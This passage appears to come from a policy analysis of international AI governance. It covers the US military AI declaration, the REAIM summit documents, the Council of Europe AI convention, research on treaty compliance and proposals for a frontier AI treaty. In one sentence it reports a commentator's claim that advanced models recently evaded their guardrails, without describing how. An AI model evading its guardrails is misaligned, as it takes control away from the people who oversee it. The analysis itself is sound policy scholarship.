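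Better evidence comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. With some exceptions, it requires senior officials to review such a weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Steene and Jenks give these reviews as an example of the oversight the declaration asks for. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the January 2023 version was still in force in March 2026, more than a year after the change of president. But the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it three weeks before the declaration. The United States had modelled the declaration on its own practice, so it complied without having to change what it did.

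In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the rules every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A new version that dropped the senior reviews without replacing them would openly contradict the declaration and be the clearest test yet of whether other endorsers object.

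The same memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing and evaluation of AI across the national security agencies, much as the declaration does. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this as a turn towards caution and attributes it to recent events, in which advanced models evaded their guardrails and the AI company Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its model Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The memorandum's stated aim is "to protect American warfighters". Klare does not cite the declaration as a cause, and there is little apparent reason to do so.

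The American record looks weakest on the promises that outsiders can check. Endorsers said they "will" continue discussions among themselves and promote the measures in other forums. If the process did stop in 2025, the United States is no longer pursuing those discussions. Its vote at the UN is also hard to reconcile with the promise to promote the measures elsewhere. A defender could reply that the text sets no timetable for the talks and does not oblige anyone to support a particular resolution. Either way, Washington could let the process lapse without notifying anyone.

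### The REAIM documents

The United States launched its declaration in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced its own non-binding document.

| Summit | Document | Endorsers | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
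| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending states at the close; 45 on the host's later list | No | No |

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, gives the counts for 2023 and 2024. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) give those for 2026. The 2026 list includes Norway and Pakistan, neither of which had endorsed the American declaration by March 2024.

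Just Security reports that China refused to endorse the Seoul document mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña document leaves the subject out, and China still did not endorse it. RSIS adds that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state either voted against a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. That includes the United States, Britain and France, even though they have announced a policy of human control themselves.

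Delegates at the 2026 summit blamed the sharp fall in support on tension between the United States and Europe, which made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. That would fit the argument of Downs and colleagues about depth, but the tension between allies looks like the better explanation because the new document is not very deep. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* "invites" states to act, and under it they would share information about their oversight voluntarily and "where consistent with national security".

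The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each would like responsible limits but fears being the only one to observe them. A document cannot remove that fear if it gives states no way to check on their rivals.

### Guidelines or a treaty?

Supporters of these texts do not usually claim that they restrain a determined government. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that armed forces are adopting AI now, with a patchwork of policies or none, while UN negotiations move slowly. Those forces want to learn how to use it safely, and meetings between militaries can teach them. This is the managerial school's case, and it is most convincing for small states. The Pentagon already had testing rules, but a defence ministry that has never tested an AI system might adopt another country's method because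 the declaration brought its officials to the meetings.

Kahn also hopes that early guidelines will grow into binding ones. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, she calls the measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". That helps explain the long list of endorsers but also suggests that the measures require little of them. Depp, who supports the declaration, concedes that talking only to states that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm".

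Opponents of the declaration want a treaty on autonomous weapons. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the February 2023 text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Spain and other states have proposed negotiating a binding ban. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal weapons that work without human control and cannot be used within the laws of war, and it would regulate other autonomous weapons.

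A clear majority of the states in the UN expert group on these weapons favoured a binding text in 2023, according to the law journal's note. But the group works by consensus, and the United States has opposed a treaty there, preferring statements of how existing law applies. Campaigners have therefore looked for a way round the group. They could use a separate conference, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines, or the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty text. The expert group's mandate runs out at the end of 2026.

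The charge that the declaration was meant to prevent a treaty is difficult to prove. Austria, which supports a treaty, endorsed the declaration and led one of its working groups, but has continued to sponsor UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. The declaration also covers every military use of AI, whereas the proposed treaty would cover only weapons.

Unlike the declaration, a treaty would legally bind its parties, but it would not by itself make breaches visible. A drone's software determines whether it waits for a human to approve each strike or chooses its own targets, and an observer on the ground could not tell which. To verify compliance, negotiators would have to agree on some form of access to weapons programmes that militaries keep secret, and the states with the most advanced programmes could still decline to join.

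## The Council of Europe convention and other binding treaties

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is a treaty, unlike the summit texts and the American declaration on military AI. It deals mainly with how AI affects people's rights, for example when a public office uses AI to decide who gets a benefit, and less with the severe dangers of frontier models that worried ministers at Bletchley and Seoul.

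### What the parties must do

Most duties in the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) have the same form: each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures towards a goal. "Shall" creates an obligation, but "maintain" lets a state rely on laws it already has. The goals are broad, such as protecting personal data, respecting equality and making sure that AI does not undermine courts or democratic institutions.

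The articles on remedies and risk are more specific. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to flag suspicious claims, and a woman loses her benefit as a result. The state must have measures to ensure that the office documents relevant information about the system, that she can learn enough to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. The state must also have a way to assess the risks of such systems, monitor them in use and, "where appropriate", test them before first use.

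The article on remedies applies only as far as a state's other international obligations already require remedies. In a House of Lords exchange in June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said, evidently as reassurance, that the convention "does not create new human rights obligations" and gives states "broad discretion" over implementation. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, her description suggests a shallow treaty, although the duties to manage risks and report on progress may be new for some states.

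The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It also does not cover research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore spend months training and privately testing a dangerous model before most of the convention applied to it. The parties must still exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

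### The choice over private companies

Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

The choice reflects a dispute during the negotiations. According to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), the United States wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies, with support from Britain, Canada and Israel. After the EU objected, American negotiators proposed letting states opt in to covering companies. The final text goes further, because no party can ignore the private sector, but it does not require parties to treat public and private bodies equally.

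The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations that use the choice differently:

- Norway declared at signature that it would apply the main chapters to private actors, without qualification.
- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them.
- The EU will apply the main chapters through its AI Act, which regulates companies that sell or use AI systems in the Union.

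If a private bank's AI system wrongly rejected a loan, Norway would have promised to apply the same chapters of the convention that cover a welfare office. Ukraine would have more room to use other measures, perhaps a sector code, provided that they suited the convention's purpose. The EU had adopted its AI Act before the convention opened for signature, so its declaration describes compliance but shows little sign that the convention constrained the EU.

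The other signatories need not choose until they ratify. Parties can amend their declarations at any time, so even Norway's choice is not permanent.

### Reports, disputes and exit

A party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public bodies and address risks from private actors. The Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined, receives the report and decides its format. The conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors.

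Each party to the convention must give one or more domestic bodies the job of overseeing compliance. These bodies must be independent and have the powers and resources they need. This could matter more than the international reports, since a national regulator may be able to demand documents that foreign diplomats would never see. But the regulator would also depend for its budget on the government it is supposed to watch.

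If two parties disagree about the convention, they must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. Neither can take the other to court without its agreement. Computer Weekly notes that the text contains no specific sanctions for a government that fails to comply.

A party can leave the convention at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a government that gave notice on 10 January would be free on 1 May. Leaving is still harder than abandoning a summit declaration, because the government has to give formal notice and its duties continue until the withdrawal takes effect.

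### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count toward the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027, so the convention was not in force in early December 2026.

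An update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, wrongly states that Britain, France, Norway and Moldova had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. None of the four had ratified it by October 2026, and no EU member state, including France, had even signed it separately from the EU. A Council of Europe presentation counts all G7 members as signatories, which is accurate only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy.

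The EU followed a much more demanding procedure to ratify the convention than to endorse the Paris statement. Ratification required the European Parliament's consent, which the endorsement had not. Parliament gave it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). Under EU law, agreements the Union concludes bind its institutions and member states. Once the convention is in force, a future EU government coalition could not treat it as a non-binding statement by its predecessor.

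Switzerland offers some evidence that preparing to ratify the convention can change policy. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the Swiss federal communications office (OFCOM), describes a draft law to implement the convention, with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Consultation is due in spring 2027. Switzerland might have regulated AI anyway, but officials are drafting these specific changes because of the convention, and there is no comparable evidence for the summit declarations.

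Britain has been less forthcoming. Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records that in February the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when the government would ratify the convention, and the minister listed international forums but gave no date. Clement-Jones asked again in June and still got no date.

### What the American signature requires

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention itself, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

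This interim duty is narrow. A state that has signed a treaty to return a painting must not destroy the painting before ratifying, but it does not have to prepare to return it. The AI convention covers nothing comparable that a signatory could destroy. A signatory that passes no AI laws has not made the convention pointless, because it could still pass them later. Even a federal law that stopped American states from regulating AI would probably not breach the duty, since the federal government could replace the states' rules with its own.

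The duty also ends when a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join. The Clinton administration signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and in May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN in a short letter that the United States did not intend to join. The first Trump administration did the same with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. The Dutch Treaty Database still lists the American signature on the AI convention, with no declaration attached. The signature has not visibly restrained the second Trump administration, and the interim duty contains little that could restrain it.

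The EU has ratified the convention, but until it enters into force, the EU too has only a duty not to defeat the convention's purpose.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how much further a treaty can go.

| | AI convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Adopt or maintain measures towards broad goals | Never develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and destroy existing stocks by a deadline |
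| Information | A report within two years | A declaration of weapons and production sites within 30 days |
| Checks | Domestic oversight bodies | International inspectors, with short-notice inspections at another party's request |
| Consequences | Negotiation and recommendations | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures and referral to the UN |
| Exit | Between three and four months' notice, without a reason | 90 days' notice, with an explanation of the extraordinary events behind the decision |

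The notice period is slightly shorter under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Leaving is unattractive because the departing state must also send an explanation to the UN Security Council, and other states would infer that it might want chemical weapons. It would also lose access to trade in some chemicals, because parties may not supply them to outsiders.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The treaty was not the only reason for this destruction, since Congress had ordered most of the American stockpile to be destroyed in 1985, before the treaty existed. But the treaty gave the United States a way to check that Russia was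 destroying its weapons too.

Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but went on using chemical weapons. Investigators from the organisation attributed several attacks to its air force, and in April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for such a grave breach. Inspection had raised *p*, the chance of detection, much more than the parties were willing to raise *C*, the penalty for being caught. No party has ever requested a short-notice inspection, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation and could lead to one in return.

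### Does binding form change behaviour?

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Members that accept it commit to leaving payments for ordinary trade free of restrictions. Because governments accepted it at different times, and some not at all, Simmons could examine what led them to commit and then to comply. Her data covered 133 countries over roughly three decades up to 1997. The IMF rarely punished members, but governments were more likely to comply when others in their region did. Simmons argued that they were protecting their reputation with investors.

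Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the countries that accepted Article VIII were not a random group. The IMF encouraged governments to remove their restrictions first, so the ones that signed were often those already willing and able to comply. Some differences between signers and non-signers, such as political will, do not appear in any dataset. When Von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with later behaviour, so that hidden factors could influence both, most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared.

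Simmons and Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They matched countries that had signed with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. But matching only accounts for measured differences between countries, and von Stein's model relies on assumptions about unmeasured ones. The exchange leaves it uncertain how much Article VIII constrained IMF members, even though the IMF publishes detailed records of their restrictions, and no comparable records exist for AI policy.

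In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. In the other fields, including human rights, security and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results.

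That finding is discouraging for the AI convention, a human rights treaty without an enforcement mechanism. But it is an average over very different agreements, and states do not add enforcement to treaties at random. They may accept it mainly where they already want the treaty to work. These studies also compare having a treaty with having none, so they do not show whether a treaty works better than a declaration with the same content.

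### The case for informality

Lipson (1991) argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* that governments often have good reasons to avoid treaties. Informal agreements are quicker to make and easier to revise, do not need ratification, and can be kept out of public view. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and refused to accept a letter recording the deal. A treaty would have taken far too long, and publicity might have ended the deal.

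The argument that declarations are faster than treaties applies well to AI. The convention took about two years to negotiate, according to GPPi, a Berlin research institute, and more than two years later it was still not in force. Every party will have to accept any amendment. The governments at Bletchley could issue a statement on frontier models within months of the summit's announcement and return to the subject at the next summit. A precise treaty rule written in 2023 might have been obsolete before it took effect.

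Secrecy matters less, because the AI declarations are public and their endorsers want people to notice them. This publicity also makes critics suspicious, because a declaration lets leaders appear to act on a danger while promising almost nothing, and may reduce the pressure for binding rules. In the June exchange in Hansard, Clement-Jones said that voluntary commitments had "clearly failed to hold either Governments or developers to account".

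Lipson accepted that informal agreements are generally less reliable, since states choose them partly to avoid putting their reputations at risk. But governments can also sign treaties for show. Britain signed the AI convention in 2024, has set no public date for ratifying it, and describes it as compatible with the country's existing approach.

### A treaty on frontier AI?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that governments had begun negotiating a binding treaty on frontier AI. They can discuss the subject at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, but it has no mandate to draft a treaty. On 12 November the European Parliament passed a resolution, mostly about AI in EU institutions, in which members also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*,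 2026). Parliament cannot open such negotiations itself.

More ambitious proposals have come from outside government. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others backed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computing power used to train models and track the chips that supply it.

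Chips are sensible to inspect because training the largest models takes a great many of them, usually in data centres that use enough electricity to be hard to hide. An inspector could not count dangerous ideas or copies of a program. A limit on computing power would also be much more precise than a requirement for "appropriate" safeguards. But it would need regular revision as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, and the United States and China would have to let others check what some of their most valuable companies were doing.

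A weak treaty can lead to a stronger one. In 1985 governments agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer, but it did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set deadlines for cuts and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The preamble to the AI convention also allows for further instruments on specific issues. But China has not signed the convention, the United States has not ratified it, and a protocol on frontier AI would have to cover the research and security work that the convention leaves out.
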